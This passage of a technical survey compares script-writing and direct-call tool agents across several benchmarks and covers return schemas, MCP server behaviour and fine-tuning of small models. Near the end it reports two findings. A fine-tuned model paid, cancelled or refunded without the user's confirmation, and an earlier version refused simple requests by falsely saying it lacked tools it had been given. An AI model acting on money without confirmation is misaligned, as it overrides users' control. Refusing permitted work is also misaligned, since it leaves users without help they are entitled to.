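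The script agent did worse on some of the three-server tasks. Felendler and colleagues found that in these runs the model had typically made a mistake in the overall plan, such as leaving out a conditional branch. Suppose the agent is told to try a second source if the first has no data. A script without that branch carries on with an empty result. An agent making direct calls reads the empty result before choosing its next call, so it can still try the second source. This is the best evidence in the three studies for a weakness that follows from how scripts work, but it comes from a handful of runs of four tasks. The paper shows its quality scores in charts without exact figures, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

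The comparison has two other limits. All three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) are old, and a current model would probably miss fewer branches. The direct agent also worked through independent branches one at a time instead of batching its calls, which accounts for part of the saving in turns.

In practice, though, direct agents may usually call one tool at a time even when they can call several. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares the two methods for robot control with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The agent that wrote code had a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. The direct agent could request several tools at once, but it called exactly one in 89% of the passes in which it used a tool. Each retry also required another model pass and returned three camera images.

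### Coding agents with a single code tool

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and a shell for running commands. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced these with one tool that runs Python and shell code. They compared this setup with the normal set of tools and with the same set without the editing tools. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.5.

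Each agent did 93 computation tasks, such as processing a data file, and 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench. A SWE-bench task describes a problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. Each agent attempted every task three times in every setup, for a total of nearly 3,500 runs, which makes this the most thorough of the three studies. The table compares the code-only setup with the cheaper of the other two setups.

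| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | none | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Repairs | Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant. The agents solved mostly the same tasks whatever tools they had, and the choice of tools mainly affected the cost.

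On repairs, the code-only setup had opposite effects on the two agents. Claude Code normally changes a file with one call that gives the old text and the new. With only the code tool, it had to write a Python script for each edit, and its output grew by 40%. The penalty tended to be larger for larger edits. Much of the extra cost also came from tasks the agent failed, where it kept trying for longer. On the 49 tasks that all three setups solved, the code-only version cost 4.1% more, which is well within the noise.

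Codex saved money on the same tasks because its scripts did more per call and returned less. It made about 17 tool calls per run instead of 23, with the same number of passes through the model. The longest 1% of outputs fell from around 40,000 characters with the normal tools, the maximum the shell tool allows, to under 17,000 with scripts. One caveat is that Codex has no setting that removes its editing tool, so the researchers could only tell the model not to use it. Their logs suggest that it almost always complied.

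These results depend on a session that stays open, so that each script can use variables from earlier ones. Yang and colleagues say that most of the saving in round trips disappears without it, but they did not test this by running the agents with the session turned off. The saving may therefore not carry over to single-use runtimes such as OpenAI's.

The study also tests scripts somewhat indirectly, because the agent could run code through the shell in all three setups. It tested whether an agent that can run code still needs dedicated tools. For files it mostly doesn't, because ordinary code can read and edit them. But code can't charge a card without a billing tool, so equal pass rates here don't show that agents would do equally well when scripts have to call outside services.

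### Which tasks suit scripts

Scripts do best when a job applies the same operation to many items and the model knows beforehand how to handle each one. In the MCP-Bench runs, the script agent did better when one call led to many independent ones, because it could run them in parallel and combine the results in code. On simple chains, both agents completed the task and the script was cheaper. Scripts suited unit conversion and scientific computing. Direct calls sometimes worked better for tasks on Wikipedia and Reddit, because the agent had to read a text before deciding what to look for next. They also sometimes worked better for retry loops with no obvious stopping point and for judgements about relevance.

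*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides larger numbers and uses tasks that change data. It simulates a game platform, a music service and a meeting tool, and sets 323 tasks such as finding the earliest free hour for four people and booking the smallest suitable room. Agents worked first with direct calls only, then with an optional extra tool for running Python code that could call the other tools. A task counts as solved only if the final database matches the expected one exactly.

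The average success rate of 12 models on the same 265 tasks rose from 54.9% to 62.7% when they could write code. Every model improved, by 2 to 15 points. Agents without the code tool made about 60 calls on each task. The gain was largest on tasks that required filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) and smallest on those that depended on an exact threshold or limit (7.6 points). Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with reasoning. That fits the other evidence, but the largest and smallest gains differ by only three points, and many tasks belong to more than one type.

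*HyperTool* (2026), which trains models to combine tool calls in blocks of code, similarly concludes that such blocks suit retrieval, filtering, computation and aggregation, as long as the model doesn't need to step in often. A prompt template from OpenAI repeats the company's advice to keep writes and approvals out of scripts. It adds that the model should use direct calls for judgements about meaning and for final validation, and that a script should not repeat completed calls. Following this advice, the agent in the invoice task would read any free-text notes about disputes itself.

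File edits don't fit neatly into this division because the result depended on the agent. A developer choosing between scripts and direct calls for file edits would have to test both with their own agent.

### Recovery from failure

An agent recovers from a failed script if it works out which actions have taken effect and finishes the job without repeating them. None of these benchmarks measures recovery, because of how they are designed.

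In the BFCL test, no tool can fail, and the run ends when the script does. The MCP-Bench agents could rewrite a failed script, but the servers in that study only look things up or compute, so running the same script twice does no harm. The coding agents must have met many errors, since a typical repair took Codex 18 passes through the model. But that study measured whether the final tests passed and what the run cost, and did not separately measure how agents handled scripts that stopped partway. These agents also worked in a disposable copy of the project, where they could open a file to see what had changed. An agent may have no similar way to check what happened after a payment request times out.

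E-Bench comes closest, because its exact check of the database catches leftover writes. In one run with direct calls, a model was asked to mark a friend as a favourite but set the flag on the wrong side of the friendship record. It noticed and set the correct flag as well, but never cleared the first one. The task passed seven of its eight checks and failed because of that extra change. However, E-Bench doesn't make tools fail on purpose, and every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the data, so no attempt has to deal with what an earlier one left behind. Its score also doesn't distinguish a script that stopped after 7 of 20 writes from one that chose the wrong songs. The benchmark does measure consistency by reporting how often a model solves a task in all three of its attempts, which was 66% for the best model with code on the common set.

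Scripts and direct calls may therefore have equal success rates but carry different risks. When a rerun is harmless, a failed script only adds one more pass through the model. In the invoice task, a rerun could charge seven customers twice. To measure this difference, a benchmark would have to make a tool fail at a known point after some writes had taken effect, let the agent continue, and then count the charges in the billing system's own records.

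## Experiments on tool results the script must guess

In the BFCL test, the stubs only echoed their arguments, so no script had to interpret a tool's result. Most real scripts have to do this at every step. The model must write code for a particular return shape (which keys the result has, and whether it is a list or a single record) before it has seen a result. An agent that calls a tool directly reads the result first, so it can handle almost any shape.

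### A list, a record and a message

Suppose the billing system has a tool, `find_invoices`, that looks up a customer's unpaid invoices. It returns a list if it finds several, a bare record if it finds one, and a sentence if it finds none:

```python
await find_invoices("Acme")
# [{"id": "INV-03", "amount": 400}, {"id": "INV-11", "amount": 250}]
await find_invoices("Birch")
# {"id": "INV-07", "amount": 900}
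await find_invoices("Cole")
# "No invoices found"
```

A model reading these results would have no trouble reporting that Acme owes $650, Birch owes $900 and Cole owes nothing. A script written with a list in mind might look like this:

```python
for name in ["Acme", "Birch", "Cole"]:
    matches = await find_invoices(name)
    owed = sum(m["amount"] for m in matches)
    print(name, owed)
```

The script works for Acme and stops at Birch. Birch's result is a single record, and looping over a record in Python gives its keys, so the script tries to look up `amount` inside the word "id" and gets an error about string indices. Cole's result is a sentence, which would cause the same error because looping over it gives its characters. The error message contains nothing about invoices, so the model has to work out what went wrong.

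A script that only counts the invoices with `len(matches)` gets no error. It reports two for Acme, two for Birch (the record has two keys) and 17 for Cole (the sentence has 17 characters). JavaScript also raises no error when a script reads a misnamed key. The read gives `undefined`, and adding that to a total gives `NaN` ("not a number").

Trying the tool once before writing the loop helps only partly, because a trial on Acme doesn't show that Birch's result will look different. The model could write code for all three shapes if it anticipated them. But the obvious rule of treating any text as "no matches" would also record a customer as owing nothing when the tool returned a timeout message.

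Such messages seem to be common. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and used GPT-4.1 to plan test calls to their tools. Of the 5,983 results returned without an error flag, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) described an error in their text. A script that relied on the flag would have missed all of these errors. Many servers needed authorisation that the test didn't have, so errors are probably rarer in normal use.

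### Agents with and without return shapes

Rai measured the effect of this guessing by running the same agents with and without a description of what each tool returns. The November 2026 study simulates a company with 12 servers and 42 tools for services such as billing, chat, logs and calendars. The tasks include adding up invoices, following a chain of lookups, and taking an action only if a condition holds. A program checks the simulated systems afterwards to determine whether the agent succeeded, so a confident but wrong final message doesn't count as success.

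Rai fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before unsealing 119 test tasks. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) did every task under four designs. In plain MCP, the agent makes direct calls with all 42 tool schemas in its context. In code mode, it searches for the stubs it needs and can run up to three scripts per task. The other two designs add a router, a small model that picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. The agent then uses direct calls in one design and scripts in the other.

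In the main experiment, each stub came with a hint that showed the result's keys and types and whether the result was a list or a single record. Rai then repeated code mode on the same tasks without the hints, so each stub showed only that the tool returned a dictionary or a list. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Plain MCP | Code mode with hints | Code mode without hints | Router and direct calls | Router and scripts |
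|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 82.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 56.3% | 67.2% |

With hints, scripts beat direct calls for all three agents, though Gemma's lead of 2.5 points could easily be chance. Code mode also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens, but part of that saving comes from looking up tools on demand rather than from the scripts. The two router designs are a fairer comparison because both start from the same short list of tools. In that comparison, scripts still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens and completed more tasks with every agent. Only Qwen's advantage holds up after accounting for the similarity among many of the tasks.

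Without the hints, Qwen failed three tasks instead of one, Gemma failed 40 instead of 13, and Nemotron failed 100 instead of 53. Gemma and Nemotron both scored about 20 points lower than they did with direct calls. A developer testing these two models would therefore conclude that scripts were a good idea only if the tests included the hints.

This nearly happened to Rai. The stubs in the first practice runs had no information about results. Nemotron completed 18.5% of the tasks with scripts and 41.2% with direct calls. After Rai added the hints and changed nothing else, the score with scripts rose to 50.4%.

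The hints also mattered more than the router, the study's original subject. Rai had expected scripts with a router to beat scripts alone, and ran another 119 tasks to check. Over all 238 tasks, the router raised Gemma's success rate from 87.8% to 94.5% and Nemotron's from 52.9% to 67.6%, and slightly lowered Qwen's. None of the router's effects on the main measure, a score that deducts for tokens and time, was statistically significant.

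The effect of the hints is large enough to hold despite most of the study's weaknesses. The 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, so they are far from independent, and the practice tasks used the same templates. Even after allowing for this, the 95% interval for the gain from hints runs from 12 to 36 points for Gemma and from 19 to 57 for Nemotron. How well the figures apply to other systems is less certain. Rai wrote the hints by hand and adjusted them on the practice tasks, so they are probably better than those a typical server provides. The simulated tools return results instantly, and the models ran in compressed form with their reasoning mode off. An agent allowed more than three scripts per task could also use one to print a sample result.

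The study also doesn't show why Qwen did so well without hints. It may have guessed the keys correctly or recovered better from wrong guesses, and small models also have other difficulties with scripts. Qwen used about 1,600 more tokens per task without the hints, which is consistent with some extra exploration.

### What earlier comparisons measured

Rai warns that any earlier comparison with undeclared return types may have measured the stubs rather than the agents. This hardly affects the BFCL results. It also matters less for the coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested, which mostly worked with files and command output, where the model can print a few lines to see what it has.

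Having to guess the format of tool results is most likely to have affected comparisons in which a script had to extract values from the results of unfamiliar tools, such as the MCP-Bench runs on live servers. Being able to retry reduces the problem in those runs but takes extra turns. If the stubs didn't specify the structure of each tool's results, stubs that did might have improved the scripts' scores.

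A benchmark that gives the model full return shapes can make scripts look more reliable than they would be with real servers that don't declare any. A fair report would include what information the model had about each result before it wrote the script.

### A fallback with no limit

Some agents fall back on direct calls when a script doesn't work, and Rai found that this can use a very large number of tokens when there are many tools. Rai tested Qwen with a router and 2,000 tools, nearly all of them irrelevant. A search first narrowed the list for the router, but with this many tools it often left out one that the task needed. In the first version of the fallback, the agent then switched to direct calls and could request more tools without limit. Each request added long schemas to the context, and some tasks reached 23 requests and 900,000 tokens.

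In the second version, the agent first tried again with scripts and a search of the full catalogue. It switched to direct calls only if that failed, with at most two requests for more tools. The mean time per task fell from 223 seconds to 16, and the success rate rose from 40% to 90%.

These figures come from only ten tasks, so the success rates are rough. The new version also changed two things at once, so the second attempt with scripts may have helped as much as the limit did. Code mode without a router matched the new version's 90% on the same tasks and took only six seconds. Plain MCP could not run because 2,000 schemas did not fit in the context window.

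### What MCP servers declare

In a deployed system, the natural source for return shapes is the server that provides the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional field for this, `outputSchema`, which describes a tool's results in the same formal way as the input schema describes its arguments. If a server fills it in, the MCP specification requires the server's structured results to match the schema and advises clients to check that they do. A result can carry data for programs in `structuredContent`, and text and other material that a model can read in `content`.

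Declaring a schema takes little work in some SDKs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, the official Python SDK builds the schema from the return type in the tool's code and checks each result against it. In the document's example, a weather service stops sending the humidity, so the call fails with an error and the client never receives the incomplete record. The name of the missing field appears only in the server's log, not in the error.

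That check suits lookups better than writes. It runs after the tool finishes, so if a charge goes through but the receipt lacks a required field, the script gets an error for a payment that succeeded.

A declared schema can also contain very little information. If a function's return type is plain text, the Python kit declares only that `result` is a string, even if the string contains a detailed record in JSON. For a class without type annotations, the kit finds no usable type, so it drops the schema without warning and sends text such as `<server.Station object at 0x7f539d75b230>`.

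A script may also have to guess the format of a list, since one server may return a bare list and another may wrap it in an object such as `{"result": [...]}`. Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required structured results to be objects, so servers had to wrap lists. The MCP proposal that removed this rule reports that the unexpected wrapper confused users of FastMCP, a popular Python kit. Servers can now send a plain list, but they must also send the data as text because older clients may reject the list.

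In the text version, the Python kit turns a list into one block of text per item, so a list with one item looks just like a bare record. A harness that passes only the text to a script would reproduce part of the `find_invoices` problem, even though the tool always returned a list.

Most tools don't declare an output schema. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub and found output schemas on 234 (12.6%). The definitions that servers do provide are usually well formed. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random, of which 195 started, and found no fatal schema errors in those 195 servers' 2,766 tools.

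*Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey, shows what a script receives instead. It covers the code of 22 popular servers:

| What the server sends | Servers | What a script has to do |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a text block | 8 | Parse the text, then guess the keys |
| Prose, Markdown or another text format | 10 | Search the text for what it needs |
| Structured data as well as text | 3 | Read the declared fields |
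| JSON in text, after dropping the schema in its own code | 1 | Parse the text, then guess the keys |

The first group includes GitHub, Notion and Stripe. The search company Exa falls between the first two groups because one of its search tools returns prose and the other returns JSON. The survey covers servers chosen to show different approaches, so its counts are not estimates for all of MCP. The survey and Shi and colleagues' count both predate the July change, which made schemas for lists easier to write.

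For a model that calls tools directly, prose can be as good as JSON. According to the survey, this is true of Context7, a server that provides documentation for the model to read. A companion page of *Structured Content vs Content* covers 18 clients, ten of which never pass structured data to the model. Server developers have therefore had little reason to provide it, which puts agents that write scripts at a disadvantage.

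*AI Agents That Can See the Future* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes agents that use their first script to print a result and learn its structure. A small test suggests that agents do better when they know the structure in advance. Five models each had to give Tokyo's temperature in Fahrenheit, ten times with a schema and structured data and ten times without. With them, every run succeeded, mostly in one or two steps. Without them, Mistral Small succeeded in seven runs and averaged 4.7 steps, while the other four models always succeeded but took longer.

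The test is only one easy question, and the schema may have helped less than the article suggests. In the article's example without a schema, the tool's description already lists the four fields, but the tool returns text that the script must parse. The version with a schema also includes a note that the model doesn't need to print the result.

Printing a result first can also use many tokens. In Microsoft's survey, half of the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer, but 16 returned more than 128,000.

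### Results that break the declaration

Even a declared schema can be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) collects faults that users reported in public code repositories. In one, a note-taking server's tool failed with the error "Structured content does not match the tool's output schema" because the result lacked required fields and had a date in the wrong format. In another, a tool for reading notebook cells returned the source code as a list with one character per line. A model reading the list might piece the code back together, but a script that counts lines would report the number of characters.

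In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a user of Apple's development software reports that the server's tool for listing open windows declares an output schema but sends no structured content, which breaks the rule completely. Stubs generated from that schema would mislead the model about what the tool returns.

These are individual bug reports, so they can't show how often declared schemas are wrong. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 18 reported problems in the handling of tool responses. Seven of those concern oversized responses, so few involve return shapes. But people report the faults they notice, and they may not notice when a script miscounts without raising an error.

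### Tools that change between versions

A schema can also be correct when the model reads it and out of date by the time the script runs. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. They then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 agents before and after. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. These agents called their tools directly and saw the new definitions from the start of each run. The changes were to tools, arguments and descriptions, so the test gives little evidence about return shapes.

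Some changes to a server's behavior don't show up in its schema. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares consecutive releases of real servers. DBHub, a database server, modified data in its read-only mode in one release and refused the same call in a later one, and comparing the two schemas would not have revealed the change. A change to GitHub's server does appear in the tool's description. If an agent asks it to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. Both versions made it private when the call said to, so stating this in the call is a simple precaution. The study also shows that a hosted agent can hold a call while the server changes, so that a different version executes it.

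MCP lets servers announce changes to their tool lists, but only 226 of the 1,470 servers in Microsoft's survey declared that they could. Even if a server announces a change, the message goes to the harness, and code that is already running can't use it unless someone has planned for that.

The harness can sometimes convert a changed result back to the expected shape. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested this by having nine models answer questions about company policies with simulated tools whose output format had changed. When the harness rejected any result that didn't match the schema, the models answered none of the questions. When it converted the results, they answered 91.3%, about as many as with unchanged tools. Conversion did not help when results were missing or out of date.

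The zero follows from the design, because a rejected result never reached the model. Shams did not test what happens when a model reads the changed result directly, as it would with direct calls, or when a script receives it unconverted. None of these experiments changes a return shape while a script is running. If an update renamed the `amount` field while the invoice script was running, the next charge would go through and the script would stop on the following line.

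## Experiments on smaller and older models

The three agents in Rai's study have similar total sizes, between 26 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but one hardly needed the return-shape hints, while the other two did much worse without them. Size could still explain the difference because, judging by their names, the two weaker models use only three or four billion parameters for each token. Training could also explain it. Newer models have usually had more training on code and tools too, so comparing an old model with a new one rarely shows which difference mattered. Comparing models of similar size, or versions of one model trained in different ways, is more informative.

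### A line break in the wrong form

Patel and colleagues blame line breaks for the low script scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini on BFCL. Where the script needed a new line, these models wrote a backslash followed by the letter n. One of the paper's examples asks for the circumference of a circle and the area of a square. With this fault, the script would reach Python as a single line:

```
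import json\nfrom stubs import circumference, area_square\nprint(json.dumps(circumference(radius=7)))\nprint(json.dumps(area_square(side=5)))
```

Outside a string, a backslash in Python means that the statement continues on the next line, so any character after it is an error:

```
SyntaxError: unexpected character after line continuation character
```

The paper doesn't establish the cause, but a likely explanation is the format in which the model had to send its script. The model had to put its Python code in quotation marks inside a shell command, and the shell command inside a JSON tool call. A JSON string can't contain an actual line break, so the model has to write `\n`, which the harness converts to one. If the model writes `\\n` instead, the script ends up with a backslash and an n. The prompt told the models to use real line breaks and avoid `\n`, which is confusing because they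 had to write `\n` to get a real line break.

The same slip does much less damage in a direct call. A `post_message` call with a stray `\n` in its text still delivers the message. Even if the model completely garbles one of 20 charge calls, the harness can run the other 19 and return an error for the bad one. In a script, one syntax error stops every call, because Python parses the whole script before it runs the first line.

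This failure is fairly harmless to the customers. The billing system has received nothing, so the model can correct the script and run it again without charging anyone twice. The BFCL test didn't allow a second attempt. A model with this fault could still pass more than half of the test, because 181 of the 309 tasks need only one call, which fits on one line.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with scripts depends on a model's generation. The dates don't support that very well:

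| Model | Version dated | Main test, direct | Main test, scripts | Chains, direct | Chains, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 81.9% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | August 2025 | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |

GPT-5-nano is smaller than GPT-5.4 mini and seven months older, but it wrote its line breaks correctly, so neither size nor age explains the fault.

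A prompt can confuse one model and not another, so the paper goes too far when it also rules out the prompt because GPT-5-nano coped with the same one. The paper says chains of dependent calls require scripts with several lines, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did about as well on chains with scripts as with direct calls. The paper's sample script for that test goes to a tool that takes Python code without a shell command around it. Removing that layer of quoting may have been enough to avoid the fault in those two models, though the paper doesn't test this and GPT-4.1 still failed. The fault seems to be specific to particular model versions and to depend on the harness as well. A developer can check for it by asking the model for a three-line script through the harness it will use.

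### Code inside a JSON wrapper

Hugging Face had a related problem with smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. The library normally extracts the code from a Markdown block in the model's output, which fails if the block is incomplete or there are several. Hugging Face's *CodeAgents + Structure* (2025) examined 15,724 recorded runs and found an extraction error in the first step of 2.4% of them. Those runs succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the rest, and took an average of 4.6 steps, compared with 3.2.

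The remedy was structured output, which restricts the model to text that fits a given format. Here the format was a JSON object with one field for the model's thoughts and another for its code. On benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics, this raised the scores of most capable models by 2 to 7 points on average. Fixing the extraction errors can explain only a little of that gain, since the overall success rate would have risen by about 0.2 points if the affected 2.4% of runs had succeeded as often as the others. Fixing errors in later steps may also have helped, but the field for thoughts could matter more because it makes the model plan before it writes code.

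Some smaller models did worse with the wrapper. In the post's example, Mistral-7B produced valid JSON, but the Python inside it couldn't run because it ended with a stray quotation mark and a comma. The format rules didn't cover the Python. Hugging Face called this drop in small models' performance a "structure tax" and recommended the wrapper for models with at least 32 billion parameters. It made that recommendation in May 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the strongest models it tested, so the threshold is mainly of historical interest.

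*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studied the same effect using questions in mathematics, science and logic instead of tool scripts. It tested ten models on answering in JSON and three other formats. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, but larger models didn't consistently lose less. When the format was requested but not enforced, Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 points and the much smaller SmolLM3-3B lost 3.4. GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, while the newer GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained one to three. Developers can apparently train this weakness away, even in their cheaper models.

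It is less clear whether the loss comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Lee and colleagues found that asking caused most of the loss, and that open-weight models recovered most of it if they answered freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite with three models on 200 school-level maths problems. Asking for JSON barely lowered scores, but enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the disagreement, since Qwen3-8B lost about nine points from the request alone on Lee and colleagues' competition problems. The same wrapper can affect two models of the same size very differently, so a developer has to test it on the model they plan to use.

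### Programs without loops

Another approach is to simplify what the model has to write. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, let a model make several ordinary JSON calls in one turn and use the results of earlier calls as arguments. A program that marks all of Dana's open tasks as complete might look like this:

```json
{"name": "list_tasks", "arguments": {"assignee": "Dana", "status": "open"}}
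{"name": "complete_tasks", "arguments": {"task_ids": "$1.tasks[*].id"}}
```

The reference in the second call means "the `id` of every task in the first result". Such a program can select fields, but it can't loop, branch or calculate. These limits let the harness work out which calls depend on which before it runs anything, and run independent calls at the same time. The harness also returns a separate result for each call, so the model doesn't lose the intermediate data as it would with a script that prints one line.

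Under these restrictions, the program for the invoice task couldn't add up the receipts or skip disputed invoices, and it would need a billing tool that charges a whole list at once. The model also still has to use the correct key name, `tasks`, to read the first result.

The harness and the checks rely on each tool's declared effect, meaning what a call does to the outside world. There are four kinds:

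| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: calculates from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for something already known |
| Read: looks without changing anything | Find calendar events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write: makes a change that can be corrected | Move an event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive: can't be taken back | Delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

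Sending an email is destructive because the recipients have read it, and a card charge would be destructive because it moves money. Each tool also declares whether repeating a call is safe and which records it reads or changes. A program can use these declarations to replay an agent's calls and find unconfirmed payments or repeated writes without a person or another model judging them. The harness also uses them to keep calls in order when they touch the same record.

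### What training changes

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned four small models, which means that they trained finished models further on new examples. About 6,000 of the 21,000 examples came from a simulated office with 18 tools, and the rest from public data on tool use. The tests used familiar kinds of office task, a harder set that included new kinds of task and irrelevant tools, and a simulated shop whose tools the models had never seen. The table shows success rates before and after training, with programs allowed:

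| Model | Parameters | Familiar tasks | Harder tasks | Unseen shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 52.6% → 99.2% | 51.7% → 81.5% | 74.4% → 82.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 25.3% → 99.0% | 20.4% → 75.1% | 12.6% → 53.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 11.2% → 68.9% | 20.0% → 52.0% | 13.9% → 39.7% |
| Falcon3-3B | 3 billion | 3.8% → 99.0% | 12.7% → 64.8% | 8.2% → 35.4% |

Before training, the smallest model did better on familiar tasks than two models about twice its size. After training, it matched Qwen3-4B on those tasks but remained far behind it in the shop. Size may therefore matter less for learning a set of tools than for applying what a model has learned to new ones, though four models are too few to settle this.

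Phi-4-mini's low starting point shows that small models can get the format of direct calls wrong too. On BFCL, the official parser found no valid calls in its answers. Most answers were prose, typically with the call written as Python code. When Kovalenko and Redchych used a more tolerant parser, the score on the benchmark's own questions rose from 0 to 24.7%. After fine-tuning, the model scored 74.5% with the official parser.

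The trained Qwen3-4B did about as well when it made one call at a time, and solved every familiar task that way, so programs weren't the reason for the higher success rates. Programs did save time. In the first trained version, they cut the number of turns with tool calls by 41% and the number of passes through the model by 25%.

Careful behaviour, such as asking before paying, transferred badly to the trained models. In the 547 shop tasks, the trained Qwen3-4B paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times, compared with 7 times for the untrained version. Success on purchases fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the training data, because the trained models often paid without asking. When the simulated user complained about the wording of the answer, a trained model sometimes placed the order again.

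During training, the models saw each tool's name, description and arguments, but not the effect declarations. They seem to have learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Kovalenko and Redchych then added the effects to the descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples. Unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. A harness that requests confirmation itself doesn't depend on the model having learned when to ask.

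Training also didn't teach the model to ask when a name was ambiguous. If two contacts had the same first name, the trained model's program could take the first match from the search, and the model never solved such a task. A first version of the model invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks.

*HyperTool* trained models to write full scripts, with loops and calculations. A larger model, GLM-5.1, solved tasks on real MCP servers to provide the examples, and the researchers kept 10,422 solutions after checking them. They tested the results on MCP-Universe, a benchmark covering financial analysis, code repositories, maps and web search:

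| Setup | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, basic setup | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Untrained, writing code with CodeAct | 20.9% | 25.5% |
| Trained on direct calls | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| Trained on scripts | 33.3% | 35.3% |

The 8B model did as well writing code without training as it did calling tools directly after training on direct calls. After training on scripts, it outscored the untrained 32B model in either setup and came within two percentage points of the trained 32B model. This is good evidence that training can make up for size, but the benchmark is small, with only 153 tasks. The 8B model solved 51 of them with scripts and 32 with direct calls. Twelve of the 19 extra tasks are in financial analysis, which requires a lot of computation.

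The 8B model did worse, at 26.9%, when it could choose between scripts and ordinary calls. A script-only agent can still work step by step, since a script can contain just one call, and 44% of the scripts did. Small models may do better when they don't have to choose between two formats.

In both studies, training on the wrong examples hurt the results. When the HyperTool researchers left in examples with failed code and tool errors, the trained 8B model scored 18.1%, below the untrained model with CodeAct. Kovalenko and Redchych's first version of Qwen3-4B solved over 99% of familiar office tasks, but its score on BFCL's own questions dropped from 88.0% to 31.4%. Public datasets had taught it to decline requests. It answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, and in 255 of those cases it said it didn't have access to a tool it had just received. Removing such examples raised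 the score to 84.8%, but the model then called tools too readily and got worse at recognising requests that none of its tools could handle.

Stronger models can make up for some missing training by reading instructions. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) gave six large models a new programming language that none had trained on. Each solved at least 12 of 32 command-line tasks, although several models' runs often ended in errors. In a separate test of running other agents in the background, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.

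### Choosing an arrangement for a small model

Some small models can call tools through scripts without special treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about four points higher with scripts than with direct calls in the main BFCL test, so a developer should try scripts before ruling them out. If the scripts fail with syntax errors, the first thing to change is how the harness passes the code. If they run but read the wrong fields, the easiest fix is to improve the stubs. Return-shape hints greatly helped Rai's two weaker agents, but those models are much larger than the ones Kovalenko and Redchych trained, and hints may help less if a model struggles to write valid code.

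If these repairs don't help, direct calls are the better choice, especially for tools that change something. The three models with faulty line breaks all scored around 80% on BFCL with direct calls, which is dependable enough. But direct calls don't make a weak model reliable. Without training, Qwen3-4B solved only about half of the familiar office tasks, even when making one call at a time.

Restricted programs suit tasks where one lookup supplies the argument for the next call. They require fewer passes through the model and keep every result, but probably only after the model has been trained. The untrained Qwen3-4B never used a reference, even though the prompt explained that it could.

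Fine-tuning brought the largest gains, and training Qwen3-4B took only about ten hours on one graphics processor. Collecting examples for the tools the agent will use is harder, and it is necessary because what the models learned about one set of tools carried over only partly to another. An outside benchmark is also worth running, because the model had started to refuse ordinary requests and the tests on familiar tools didn't show it.

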